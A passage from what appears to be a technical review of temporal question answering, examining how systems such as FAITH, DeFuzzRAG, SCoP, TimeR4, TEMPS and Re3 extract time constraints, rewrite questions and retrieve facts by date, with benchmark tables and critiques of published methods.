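The lower score on TimeQuestions is partly misleading, though. Jia and colleagues manually checked 100 questions from each set that FAITH had answered correctly both with and without the filter. The share of answers that relied on evidence that violated the time constraint or was unrelated to it fell from 8% without the filter to 0% with it on TIQ, and from 13% to 1% on TimeQuestions. For a question about Taylor Lautner's films in 2011, the unfiltered version gave the right film, *Abduction*, but relied on a cast list with no date, so it might well give the same film for 2015.

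The researchers also replaced the dates in 500 questions with random ones, such as 12 October 6267, so that no correct answer existed. FAITH returned no answer for 467 of them. Some of its mistakes came from treating any four-digit number as a year, including the ID number of a Swiss village.

A user who types "1533" instead of "1553" has given a clear but wrong constraint, and may need an answer rather than a refusal. Jia and colleagues suggest answering without the filter in such cases and adding a warning. This raised the scores on both test sets, but by less than half a point.

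### Vague dates and DeFuzzRAG

Systems that search text often turn the constraint into a time window. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes a prompt that produces a question's entities, a version of the question with all time expressions removed, and a window with a start and an end. MRAG similarly separates the question from its constraint, while TCC-RAG uses rules to match cue words. A window works well for "in 1975", but it can't express "first" or "last", so a system has to store those separately.

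Some time expressions, such as "a few years after the war", have no clear limits. *DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses a small language model to turn them into date ranges. The model first gives the question a range. An ordinary search then finds five passages, and the model estimates a range for each, using the question as context. The system keeps every passage whose range overlaps with the question's and searches again if too few remain.

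In the paper's worked example, the question is about Cold War events before 1975. The filter correctly removes three passages about the late 1970s and 1980s. It keeps one about the 1970s, because that decade began before 1975, and one comparing the Cold War with the Napoleonic era, which the model dated 1799 to 1991. Keeping any passage whose date range overlaps the question's is useful when dates are uncertain, but it favors passages the model could date only broadly, because a wide range overlaps almost any time constraint.

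Chen and colleagues report that DeFuzzRAG raises the hit rate by 15.7%. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the top five passages is relevant and from the right time. They measured it on 1,000 pairs of questions and Wikipedia passages, each in an exact version and a vague version written by GPT-4o.

| System | Exact dates | Vague dates |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet (search by meaning) | 79.1% | 67.1% |
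| BGE (search by meaning) | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| DeFuzzRAG (MPNet with Llama 2 7B) | 81.3% | 77.7% |

The 15.7% matches DeFuzzRAG's relative gain over MPNet on vague dates, which is 10.5 percentage points in absolute terms. MPNet is a reasonable baseline, since DeFuzzRAG is built on it. But switching from MPNet to BGE, which has no special handling for dates, gives about two thirds of that gain, and DeFuzzRAG beats BGE by 3.4 points. DeFuzzRAG also takes 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.7 for MPNet and 1.1 for BGE.

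The experiment tests constraint mining only indirectly. Chen and colleagues call the test questions vague, but in their examples the vagueness is mostly in the passages, and the questions contain plain years such as 1917. Most of the gain probably comes from dating the passages. The paper doesn't report results for a version that interprets only the question.

A question that is vague about time may have no correct date range. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) tested four models in *TRAVELER* on 3,300 questions about household events, such as whether Tom "just" washed a mug. They based the reference answers for vague words on surveys of how readily people would use each word after a given delay. All four models did worst on words like "just", "recently" and "some time ago", including the strongest, a GPT-4 version from early 2024. People gradually become less willing to say "recently"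 as more time passes after an event, so any fixed cutoff will be wrong for some users.

Systems can also misread everyday expressions that have a definite meaning. *SAGE*, a sleep-care assistant (not the memory system of the same name described earlier), handled simple requests without error but sometimes turned "this week" into a range that extended into the future, for which it had no sleep data.

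### Anchor events that happen more than once

Most descriptions of constraint mining assume that an anchor event has one date. In the Iraq example, Obama visits on both 7 and 9 January, so "after Obama's visit" could refer to either. SCoP keeps all the dates it finds for an anchor and accepts a fact that satisfies the constraint for at least one of them. If the anchor's occurrences run from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, and a candidate fact from *l* to *u*, the rule amounts to this:

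after: *l* > min(*u*ᵢ)  before: *u* < max(*l*ᵢ)

"After" therefore means after the earliest occurrence, and "before" means before the latest. This avoids discarding a correct answer, but it lets in strange ones. For "Who was the first to visit Iraq after Obama?", the constraint becomes "after 7 January", the date of Obama's earliest visit in the example. Only his own visit on 9 January satisfies it, so the filter would leave Obama as the only candidate.

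A user may not notice that a question's time constraint is ambiguous. Piryani and colleagues give the example of a question about the economic crisis "during Trump's presidency", which could mean a crisis between 2017 and 2021 or a more recent one, now that Trump is in a second term. According to their survey, systems often assume the most recent crisis, misread the temporal anchor or miss the ambiguity. They suggest that systems learn to ask the user for clarification, which seems better than any fixed rule when the possible answers differ.

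### Periods and mixed precision

An anchor event that lasts for years has a start date and an end date, and the relation in the question determines which one to use. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Framework based Query Generation for Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, point out that "before WWI" requires the war's start, 1914. "After WWI" requires its end, 1918. A system that reduces the war to a single date will get one of these wrong. It will count an event from 1916 as after the war if it uses 1914, or as before the war if it uses 1918. Testing on MultiTQ can't reveal this mistake because the dataset's events are points in time.

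SCoP stores the start and end of a period, but it has trouble with "30 days after" because it accepts a fact that falls 30 days after either one. This makes no difference for a one-day event, but for a war, SCoP accepts something that happened 30 days into the fighting.

Date precision causes a different problem. SCoP expands a year into the days from 1 January to 31 December, and it counts one event as "after" another only if it starts later than the other ends. Gao and colleagues record Obama's presidency as ending in 2016, so "after 2016" correctly finds Trump, who took office in 2017. Su and colleagues record it as ending in 2017. SCoP would then place the end of Obama's presidency on 31 December 2017 and the start of Trump's on 1 January 2017, so the filter would reject the right answer. A TIQ question about the football manager Antoine Raab has the same structure, since he left FC Nantes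 and joined Stade Lavallois in the same year, 1949.

Accepting equal dates would fix these cases but break the Iraq question. SCoP has a precision field but uses it only for "equal" constraints such as "in the same month", where it rounds both dates before comparing them.

Some time constraints don't need a date. Ding and colleagues give the example "Where was John Lennon standing when he was shot?" Wikidata's entry for the murder includes the location, whereas comparing dates would require a dated record of everywhere Lennon ever stood. Similarly, a "replaces" link shows who followed Kennedy as president. Their system can use such links as well as dates. Removing this ability lowered Hits@1 from 41.3% to 35.4% on the TimeQuestions items that relate two events or an event and a date, but didn't change it on TempQuestions, an older and smaller set.

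### Two constraints in one question

"Who was the first to request a meeting with Togo in 2005?" combines a date with an order. Su and colleagues found that few methods paid attention to such combinations, and some later designs still have limited ways to represent them. One prompt in *MemoTime* (2025) assigns each question exactly one type from a list that includes "before-last" and "after-first" but not "first in 2005", a type found in MultiTQ. A later prompt states the constraints in more detail and may recover what the label omits. FAITH's frame holds only one relation and one date. In the manual check, the only answer that violated its time constraint was to a question with two such constraints.

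SCoP can store any number of constraints and keeps "first" and "last" separate from them, so the code always applies the date limits before it sorts. The order of steps matters for comparisons too. The SAGE sleep assistant failed on questions such as "this week vs. last week" because it combined the data before selecting the weeks.

Even with a suitable format, a system can misread a question's time constraint. With Qwen2.5-14B, SCoP scored 89.5% on MultiTQ's single-step questions and 65.3% on its multi-step ones. In TimelineCronQ-R, the evidence left after filtering contained a correct answer for only 74.7% of the complex questions. For the rest, no generator could have found the answer in the evidence, however well it handled dates.

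Nested constraints are even harder. Ding and colleagues give an example that their system can't handle, a question about the second US president elected after the shooting of a certain artist's last husband. The artist is Yoko Ono, so the anchor event is John Lennon's death in December 1980. Ronald Reagan had won his first election a month earlier and won again in 1984. The second president elected after the shooting is therefore George H. W. Bush if re-election counts and Bill Clinton if it doesn't. A system could find every date correctly and still have to guess whether the user meant to count re-election.

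## Rewriting the question with an explicit date

FAITH and SCoP store a question's time constraint separately from its wording. TimeR4 instead writes the anchor event's date into the question, so the later stages receive the date as part of an ordinary question.

### Finding and inserting the date

Earlier systems usually began with entity linking, which matches the names in a question to entries in the graph. ICEWS, the event data behind MultiTQ, has no tool for this, so Qian and colleagues compare the whole question with every stored fact. The off-the-shelf Sentence-BERT encoder is probably good enough for this first search, which is easier than the second. The question names the Danish Ministry, so the ministry's visit should score highly, whereas nothing in the question points to Jack Straw.

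The search also returns visits by Bayh, Obama and others, because they match "visit Iraq". GPT-3.5 Turbo receives these facts with the question and has to pick the right one. It is prompted to give a date "from the provided facts or your knowledge", with the further instruction, "If you are not sure about the answer, return the original questions."

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | After the Danish Ministry, who was the first to visit Iraq? |
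| Rewritten | After 2016-01-05, who was the first to visit Iraq? |

The prompt includes one worked example, which seems to contain a mistake. It supplies the fact (Juan Carlos I, praise or endorse, Vietnam, 2006-02-22) and uses that date to rewrite "After Vietnam, who was the first to praise Juan Carlos I?" Qian and colleagues put the subject first in their other facts, so this one should mean that the Spanish king praised Vietnam. Answering the question requires the date when Vietnam praised the king. The example therefore steers the model toward using facts with the right names in the wrong roles. The encoder is unlikely to prevent this, because both versions use the same words and probably get similar vectors.

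Hits@1 on MultiTQ falls by about 12 points without rewriting, but Qian and colleagues don't report how often the inserted dates are correct.

### Dates from the model's memory

The prompt lets the model use its own knowledge to handle events missing from the graph. For example, "Who was the first president of the US after World War II?" becomes a question about the first president "after 1945".

This partly brings back the problem that TimeR4 is meant to solve, because the date now comes from a language model's memory. The prompt also doesn't limit this to famous events. If the search misses the ministry's visit, GPT-3.5 may still generate a date for it, and many MultiTQ questions need a date correct to the day.

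Models are much worse at recalling the exact day of an event than the year. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on dating events listed on Wikipedia. When the models had to give the exact day instead of just the year, accuracy fell by 27% for GPT-4 and by 75% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Poorly guessed dates may not improve a search at all. *TempRetriever* (2025) trained a small model to predict the year of an event, from 1987 to 2007, based on a short description. The model was right 20% of the time and off by 3.5 years on average. The paper then used these predictions to search a news archive for answers to 1,000 implicit questions. In one version of the system, the top passage contained the answer for 41.7% of the test questions, compared with 41.9% for an ordinary search that ignored dates. When questions stated their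 dates, the same version raised this figure from 63.0% to 68.0%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, and a modern language model would presumably guess dates better.

Returning the original question prevents bad guesses only if the model detects its own uncertainty, which GPT-3.5 rarely did on TDBench's unanswerable questions. It is unclear what TimeR4 does with an unchanged question, because the reranker needs a date. Qian and colleagues assume that every question has one after rewriting, except questions that ask for a date.

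Still, no date is often better than a wrong one. In another test, Wallat and colleagues took 3,000 news questions that ended with a year, then removed the year or changed it. The models answered from memory. The table shows how often they still gave the answer to the original question:

| Model | Correct year | No year | Year off by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.2% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
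| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.8% | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| Jamba 1.5 52B | 38.5% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Command R+ 104B | 40.4% | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 23.0% | 13.3% |

All six models did worse with a year off by one than with no year. (The "no year" column counts only questions that the model also got right with the year, so its figures may be slightly too low.) Results were less consistent for larger errors. With a year off by five, two models did slightly better than with no year, which is hard to explain. A wrong date could do more harm in TimeR4 than in this test, because TimeR4's reranker also uses the date to exclude facts.

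### How a wrong rewrite affects the answer

The next table shows some possible errors in rewriting the Iraq question, assuming that every later stage works perfectly on the five visits in the example.

| Error | Rewritten question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 2016-01-05, who was the first to visit Iraq? | Jack Straw |
| Date taken from Bayh's visit | After 2016-01-04, who was the first to visit Iraq? | Danish Ministry |
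| Day left out | After January 2016, who was the first to visit Iraq? | Nobody |
| "After" changed to "before" | Before 2016-01-05, who was the first to visit Iraq? | Evan Bayh |
| "First" left out | After 2016-01-05, who visited Iraq? | Jack Straw and Obama |

The wrong-date error could easily happen if the search missed the ministry's visit. A similarity search always returns the closest facts, even when none is correct, so GPT-3.5 would still receive a list of visits to Iraq with plausible dates. *TCC-RAG* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a system that looks up facts by name and relation. When that lookup finds nothing, the system falls back on a search by meaning, but it can't reliably detect when the lookup has returned the wrong facts.

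An anchor event that happened several times is a problem even when the search works. *RTQA* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the facts its system retrieved for a MultiTQ question, including visits to France by the Greek politician Georgios Papandreou in 2005, 2010 and 2011. If a user asked who was the first to visit France after Papandreou, any of these dates could be the right one. TimeR4's rewritten question would normally include only one of them, whereas SCoP would keep them all.

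Replacing an event with a less precise date can also exclude correct answers. World War II ended in September 1945 and the United Nations was founded that October, so rewriting "after World War II" as "after 1945" would exclude the UN.

Once the date is in the question, later stages have no record of where it came from. "After 2016-01-05" is the same text whether GPT-3.5 copied the date from the ministry's visit, copied it from someone else's visit or produced it from its training data. Piryani and colleagues point out that most temporal question-answering systems treat all dates as exact, and that this causes more problems when an answer depends on several steps.

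Gong and colleagues give an example of how such an error spreads. The question is what job Churchill had when Stalin's leadership of the Soviet Union ended. One step gives the year as 1929 instead of 1953, so the final answer is Chancellor of the Exchequer instead of prime minister. The last step was correct for the year it was given, since Churchill was Chancellor in 1929.

A correct date doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Another of their examples asks which country North Korea's government delegation visited last before Kuwait. Rewriting correctly turns "before Kuwait" into "before 2014-06-04", but the model still answers Vietnam instead of South Korea, because it also has to find the latest visit before that date. (The example itself has a flaw. It lists a visit to China in 2008 and one to South Korea in 2006, which would make China the later of the two.)

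### Changes to the time constraint

A language model that rewrites a question can change more than the anchor event. *ChronoQG* describes three kinds of error, of which the most serious are leaving out a constraint and changing one. In one example, the question should ask who received a Lithuanian honor after Jerzy Bahr (2005) but before Krzysztof Krajewski (2019). The model left out "before Krajewski", so Krajewski is also a correct answer to its question.

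A constraint added during rewriting may do no harm, but it could also exclude the right answer. In one harmless case, a model rewrote a question about who received a Bavarian medal in the same year as Kai Frobel, adding "but not in the same year as Caroline Link". Frobel received the medal in 2015 and Link in 2008, so the answer stayed the same.

These examples come from models that were writing new questions from facts, which is harder than replacing one phrase in an existing question. They apply to TimeR4 only by analogy, and *ChronoQG* doesn't report how often each error occurs. Another of its examples is closer to TimeR4's task because it starts with a complete question. The original asks about a player whose time at a club overlapped with Alex Ferguson's time as its coach. The rewritten version asks who played for Ferguson's team "between 1996 and 2013". It reads better, but a player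 who joined before 1996 and left after that year would meet the overlap condition and yet might not count as having played "between" those dates.

### Effects on the search

Rewriting sometimes makes search results worse for non-temporal queries. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model clarify search queries and add context, then measured how highly the relevant documents ranked in the top ten results. The ranking score fell by 9.0% on finance questions, rose by 5.1% on questions about COVID-19 and barely changed on scientific claims. The COVID-19 result is uncertain because that set has only 50 queries.

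Small changes in wording caused some of the largest effects. In one finance query, the model changed "transfer" to "rollover", and the relevant document dropped from first place to outside the top ten. Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" helped because most of the documents used the newer name.

Other research broadly agrees that the benefit of rewriting depends on the search. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) concludes that rewriting helps most when questions and evidence are worded very differently. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), rewriting tended to help weaker retrievers and hurt stronger ones, and every rewriting method lowered the scores of the best retriever tested.

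These systems mostly rephrase or expand a query. TimeR4 adds a date that the original question lacked and should leave everything else unchanged. Kotte's results support this restraint. On the finance questions, rewriting lowered the ranking score for 42% of queries when the prompt allowed the model to expand freely, but for only 24% when the prompt required it to keep technical terms and add no new constraints.

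A system could also rewrite only the questions that need it, but the evidence on this is mixed. Kotte trained a simple classifier to predict which rewrites would do harm, and it performed only slightly better than chance. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that rewriting generally helped, and that a system that decided case by case did best. That system used a language model to decide, which may explain the difference. The choice is often easier for temporal questions, because a question that already states its date doesn't need an anchor event replaced.

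Rewriting may also help the generator more than the search. The rewriter in *R²Adapter* (2026) spells out the relations in a question without adding outside facts. It raised the share of relevant evidence found by less than 1.5% in most settings, and the researchers think it improved answers mainly by making the question's structure clearer. TimeR4's inserted date could help in a similar way, since comparing dates is easier when the question already contains one. The drop in Hits@1 without rewriting doesn't show whether it does, because removing the date affects the search, the reranker and the generator at once.

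### Checking the rewritten question

*ChronoQG* uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each question, then checks the rewrite by having GPT-5-mini answer it using only the supporting facts. If the answer differs from the known correct one, a second rewriter uses information about the error to rewrite the question again. The program discards the question if the new version also fails.

The check's accuracy depends heavily on the model that does it. On 500 questions that a program built directly from the facts, GPT-5-mini was right 92.0% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 58.6%. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the program would have rejected about two in five sound questions.

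TimeR4 couldn't use this check as it stands, because a system answering a user's question doesn't have the correct answer. TimeR4 could instead use a second model to check whether the original and rewritten questions contain the same conditions. That might catch a missing "first", but it wouldn't catch a wrong date unless the second model also had the facts.

Gong and colleagues use a backup that works without knowing the correct answer. Their system breaks a question into smaller ones and combines the results, but it also answers the larger question directly from retrieved facts. A language model then chooses between the two answers. In the Stalin example, the direct search finds 1953 and corrects the error. Without this second answer, Hits@1 on MultiTQ's multi-step questions falls from 42.4% to 34.1%, while the score on single-step questions barely changes. Some of the gain may come from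 correcting mistakes other than wrong dates. The system makes about four model calls per question.

Rewording the question several ways is less useful against wrong dates. The system in *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) rewrites a question with synonyms when the first search finds too little, and tells the model to answer "None" if the evidence is insufficient. The synonyms could help when the search misses the anchor event. But if every version contains the same wrong date, the results will probably be wrong in the same way.

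A simpler safeguard would be to have the language model pick only the fact about the anchor event. Ordinary code could then insert that fact's date, leaving words such as "after" and "first" as the user wrote them. The code could also check that the names are in the right roles, which would have caught the problem in the Juan Carlos example. This would prevent the model from supplying dates from memory or accidentally changing the constraint, but it couldn't determine which of Papandreou's visits to France the user meant.

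## Retrieving facts by date as well as by meaning

TimeR4 rewrites the Iraq question as "After 2016-01-05, who was the first to visit Iraq?" and searches its fact store a second time. The store holds many facts about visits to Iraq that differ only in the visitor and the date. An ordinary encoder is bad at retrieving the right ones because it treats dates like any other text.

### Why similarity can't compute "after"

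A retriever scores facts higher when they resemble the question. If the question asks what happened "after 2016-01-05", a fact dated 2016-01-05 tends to score higher than one dated 2016-01-06 because it matches the question's date exactly, even though the answer must have a later date. In the example, the fact with the matching date is the ministry's own visit.

Better date vectors don't easily fix this. Suppose one number in each fact's vector is its date *t*, counted in days, and an "after" question multiplies that number by 1. Later facts then score higher, but there is no cutoff at 5 January. Obama's visit on 9 January ranks first, and Straw's ranks below every later visit in the store. Subtracting the question's date doesn't help, because it lowers every fact's score by the same amount. Since the retriever keeps only a short list, it could drop Straw's visit altogether.

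A vector with hundreds of numbers can represent a date cutoff in more complicated ways, but an encoder would have to learn this from examples. Most encoders train on texts with similar meanings, where "before 1995" and "after 1995" look much the same.

In *MRAG*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested how three off-the-shelf models handle dates. They varied the relation in the question ("before", "after" or "as of") and the date in the passage, for example from 1958 to 1965, and recorded the similarity scores. One model was Contriever, a retriever that encodes the question and passage separately. The other two, MiniLM and a model based on Google's Gemma language model, were rerankers.

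All three models gave their highest scores when the question and the passage had the same year. Scores were also unusually high when the month and day matched but the year didn't, which suggests the models were matching strings. Contriever and MiniLM showed similar patterns for "before" and "after". Gemma did better on "after", giving later dates fairly high and steady scores, but it scored earlier dates too low for "before" and "as of". MiniLM reads the question and passage together, so encoding them separately can't fully explain these errors.

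A matching date can outweigh the topic. For a question about which two teammates had hit the most home runs in a season "as of 1988", Gemma's top passage mentions 1988 but is about the career record for a father and son. The passage with the answer, about two teammates who hit 115 between them in 1961, doesn't mention 1988.

### Rewording the time constraint

If retrievers depend on matching dates, they should perform worse when the date in a question changes, even if the answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues built a test set called TempRAGEval to check this. It has 1,000 questions, half based on TimeQA and half on SituatedQA. Of these, 243 are original questions and 757 have a reworded time constraint.

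One original question is who owned the *Arnolfini Portrait* between July and November 1842. The answer is the National Gallery in London, which has had it since 1842. The reworded question is who its last owner was "after 1700". The answer is the same, but a passage containing "1842" no longer shares a date with the question. Two annotators had to approve each reworded question, and annotators also marked at most two Wikipedia passages that support each answer.

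The researchers had Contriever search Wikipedia and Gemma rerank its top 100 passages. The table shows the results for the first-ranked passage on the SituatedQA part:

| Measure | Original questions (120) | Reworded questions (380) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall: the passage contains a correct answer | 85.8% | 54.7% |
| Evidence recall: annotators had marked the passage as support | 45.0% | 20.3% |

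Answer recall overcounts successes because a passage can mention the right name by coincidence, while evidence recall undercounts them because other passages may also support the answer. Both fell steeply, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the drop. Date matching may not account for all of it, though. The annotators sometimes added words such as "first" or "last" and edited the questions to sound more natural, which could also have made the search harder.

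This result suggests that rewriting alone may not be enough. TempRAGEval's questions state their dates, as TimeR4's do after rewriting, and the retriever still often ranked the wrong passage first. But the top five passages included one with a correct answer for 82.6% of the reworded questions, so better ranking could fix many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues' system improves the ranking by scoring topic and time separately.

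### Training TimeR4's encoder on wrong dates

TimeR4 addresses the problem by training the encoder to be sensitive to dates. It uses contrastive training, which adjusts the encoder so that texts that belong together (positive pairs) get similar vectors and texts that don't (negative pairs) get different ones.

Qian and colleagues trained Sentence-BERT this way for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. They made the negatives by randomly changing parts of the correct fact:

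| Kind of pair | Fact paired with the Iraq question |
|---|---|
| Positive | (Jack Straw, visit, Iraq, 2016-01-06) |
| Wrong time | (Jack Straw, visit, Iraq, 2017-01-05) |
| Wrong content | (Jack Straw, consult, Iraq, 2016-01-06) |
| Both wrong | (Evan Bayh, consult, Iraq, 2017-01-05) |

The encoder has to use both topic and date to reject the two negatives, because the wrong-time negative has the right people and places and the wrong-content negative has the right date.

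But the wrong-time example is wrong only because Straw's visit took place on another day. Its date, 5 January 2017, still satisfies the constraint "after 5 January 2016". Random changes will often produce negatives like this, which could teach the encoder to prefer dates close to the one in the question, whether they fall before or after it.

Closeness in time is still a useful clue on MultiTQ, because the answer to an After First question is the nearest matching event after the date, and the answer to a Before Last question is the nearest one before it. However, Bayh's visit and Straw's are each one day from the ministry's, so closeness can't distinguish them.

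Qian and colleagues took their loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, from *Time-Aware Representation Learning for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Son and Oh, 2023). Son and Oh chose their wrong dates more carefully, using a program that picks years by rule so that the wrong year always breaks the question's time constraint. For the question "Who worked in the Salvation Army before 1995?", the positive example is a sentence about Harry, who joined in 1991, and the wrong-time negative is about Katie, who joined in 2002.

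Son and Oh trained models to find answers within a passage, so their results apply only indirectly to retrieval. Adding the contrastive loss raised F1 on TimeQA by 0.8 to 2.8 points for three models and lowered it by 0.2 points for a fourth.

They also found that learning about time can make a model worse at matching topics. Training one model on TimeQA raised the share of answers it took from sentences with a suitable date from 51.5% to 68.0%, but the share taken from sentences on the right topic fell from 88.8% to 79.3%. *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar problem in embedding models, where training for temporal tasks often makes ordinary search by meaning worse. Keeping two retrievers and sending each question to the suitable one avoids this, but takes more resources to train and run. TimeR4 keeps the untrained encoder for its first search, but its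 second search still has to match topics as well as dates, so training could make that search worse at matching topics.

### An error in the printed loss

Qian and colleagues print the loss as

*L* = Σ [*w*ₚ *Y* exp(φ) + *w*ₙ (1 − *Y*) exp(1 − φ)]

Here *Y* is 1 for a positive pair and 0 for a negative one, *w*ₚ and *w*ₙ are weights, and φ is the cosine similarity between the question and the fact.

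With that definition, the formula has the opposite of its intended effect. Training makes the vectors in a positive pair less similar, because this reduces exp(φ), the only term that counts for that pair, and it makes the vectors in a negative pair more similar, because only exp(1 − φ) counts there.

The formula works if φ is a distance, usually 1 minus the cosine. The table compares the two readings, with both weights set to 1:

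| Pair | Cosine | Loss if φ is similarity | Loss if φ is distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right fact, good match | 0.9 | 2.46 | 1.11 |
| Right fact, poor match | 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.46 |
| Wrong fact, good match | 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.46 |
| Wrong fact, poor match | 0.1 | 2.46 | 1.11 |

The loss should be low when the right fact matches well or the wrong fact matches poorly, and only the last column has this property. Son and Oh give the same formula but define the term as "CosineDistance", so the TimeR4 version is probably a notation error. An encoder trained on the TimeR4 version would learn to prefer wrong facts, and the system probably would not have beaten earlier ones with it. Anyone rebuilding the system from the paper should use cosine distance.

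The paper is also unclear about which questions the encoder trains on. The definition of φ uses the rewritten question, but the printed algorithm trains the encoder before rewriting the questions. If the encoder trained on the original questions, the implicit ones would have had no date to compare with the fact's date.

### Giving the date its own vector

In TimeR4, the date is part of the text of each fact. *TempRetriever* encodes the date separately, then fuses the date's vector with the text's. It tests four ways to combine them: placing one vector after the other ("stacking"), adding them, subtracting one from the other, and multiplying them number by number.

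The choice affects what the search compares. Let *x* be a text vector and *y* a date vector, with *q* for the question and *p* for the passage. The score is the dot product of the fused vectors, so stacking gives

score = *x*_q · *x*_p + *y*_q · *y*_p

The dot product of two stacked vectors is the similarity of the texts plus the similarity of the dates. Adding the text and date vectors instead produces two extra terms, *x*_q · *y*_p and *y*_q · *x*_p, which compare the question's text with the passage's date and the question's date with the passage's text. These terms have no obvious meaning. Stacking avoids them but doubles the length of the vectors, from 768 numbers to 1,536.

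The date vector doesn't include words such as "before", so with stacking, the date part of the score is the same for "before 1995" and "after 1995". Any difference must come from the text part.

This matters less on the paper's two test sets, which consist of questions about old news. ArchivalQA draws on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and ChroniclingAmericaQA on American newspapers from 1800 to 1920. A newspaper usually reports an event soon after it happens, so a publication date close to the question's date is a good sign that an article is relevant.

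The baseline is Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a standard retriever that compares only the texts. According to the 2025 preprint, TempRetriever improved on DPR's top-1 accuracy by 6.63% on ArchivalQA and 9.56% on ChroniclingAmericaQA. The larger gain is less dependable because it was measured on 1,268 test questions, compared with 7,783 for ArchivalQA.

### A separate score for time

Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, leave the existing retriever unchanged and add a small model that scores only time. This avoids the risk of damaging the retriever's ability to match topics. The final score is a weighted average:

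score = (1 − α) × topic similarity + α × time similarity

The time similarity is designed to be asymmetric. A passage about all of 2020 may answer a question about 1 July 2020, but a passage about 1 July contains little information about the rest of the year. Cosine similarity gives the same result in both directions, unless the encoder treats questions and passages differently.

To train the model, Hassani and colleagues turn each date or period into a bell curve. The center of the curve, μ, is the middle of the period, and its variance, σ², is the square of the length in days divided by 12. They then compare the question's curve (1) with the passage's curve (2) using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

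*D* = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

The training label is 1/(1 + *D*), which is 1 for identical periods. The formula gives these values:

| Question's date | Passage's date | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2020 | 2020 | 0.156 |
| 1 January 2020 | 2020 | 0.127 |
| 31 December 2019 | 2020 | 0.126 |
| 1 July 2019 | 2020 | 0.081 |
| 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 0.00001 |

The first and last rows show the intended asymmetry. In the second and third, the last day of 2019 gets almost the same label as the first day of 2020. This is a weakness of the bell curve, which has no sharp edge and so can't enforce a strict time limit.

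The asymmetry also suits some questions better than others. The facts that answer "Who visited Iraq in January 2016?" are dated to single days within that month, and matching a longer period to a day within it is the direction that scores lowest. A passage dated only "January 2016" would get a higher time score than one that gives the exact day.

The researchers generated about 60 million training examples this way and tested the system on three sets of questions. The table shows the results with E5, a small encoder. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average over all questions of a score that is 1 if the first correct passage is at the top, ½ if it is second, and so on. Recall@5 is the share of correct passages that reach the top five. The last column shows results with SUTime, a rule-based program for recognizing dates, in place of the trained time model.

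| Test set | Measure | E5 alone | E5 with TEMPS | E5 with SUTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | MRR | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| TimeQA | Recall@5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| TempReason | MRR | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TempReason | Recall@5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| TS-Retriever | MRR | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| TS-Retriever | Recall@5 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The gain on TimeQA is large. The method also improved the answers of a generator, Qwen2.5-7B, that read the top five passages. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 29% to 38%. Using the time score alone, without topic similarity, gave 35%, which beats E5 alone. Topic similarity matters less here than in a search of a large collection, because each TimeQA question has candidates from a single article and nearly all of them are on topic. The result for the time score alone probably wouldn't hold on MultiTQ, where the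 search covers every event in the graph.

On TempReason, which tests date arithmetic and the timing of events, MRR rose and Recall@5 fell for all four encoders, though the MRR gain for E5 wasn't statistically significant. The researchers chose α separately for each test set to maximize MRR on held-out questions. For TempReason this gave time a weight of 0.8, which moved some correct passages to the top but pushed others out of the top five. A generator that needs several facts could therefore do worse.

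SUTime also beat TEMPS on TempReason with every encoder. Hassani and colleagues attribute this to the regular wording of the questions, which makes simple rules effective. MultiTQ's questions come from templates too, so rules might work equally well there.

### Relevance and recency

A retrieved document can match the date in a question and still be outdated. For example, someone who asks about the weather in Battle Creek, Michigan, on 1 August 2025 needs a forecast for that day, preferably the latest one. *Re3* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls these two requirements relevance and recency.

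Re3 starts with the top 50 passages from an ordinary search. It extracts the dates and calculates two gaps in days. One is between the question's date and the date mentioned in the passage, and the other is between a reference date, such as today, and the passage's publication date. A small neural network uses these gaps to adjust the passage's vector. Re3 then combines the resulting time score with the original topic score, using a weight learned in training.

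Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions with a stated year, questions that need the newest version of a document, and weather questions that need both. The table shows how often the correct passage came first:

| System | Stated year | Newest version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 (search by meaning) | 70.5% | 38.0% | 10.9% |
| TempRetriever | 91.3% | 37.2% | 56.5% |
| Re3 | 92.0% | 64.9% | 74.2% |

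In the last two tests, the researchers added each document's date to the text given to BGE-M3, but the model made little use of it. Re3 is barely ahead of TempRetriever on questions that only require matching a year, and its advantage comes from recency. These figures are for the September 2025 version of Re3. The version published at ACL 2026 has a different design.

Another of their experiments shows how poorly ordinary embeddings represent the distance between dates. The researchers encoded the two dates as text and used the difference between the vectors instead of the gap in days. The score on questions with a stated year fell from 92.0% to 70.7%, almost exactly what BGE-M3 scores with no time component. A system that needs the distance between two dates should therefore calculate it from the dates themselves.

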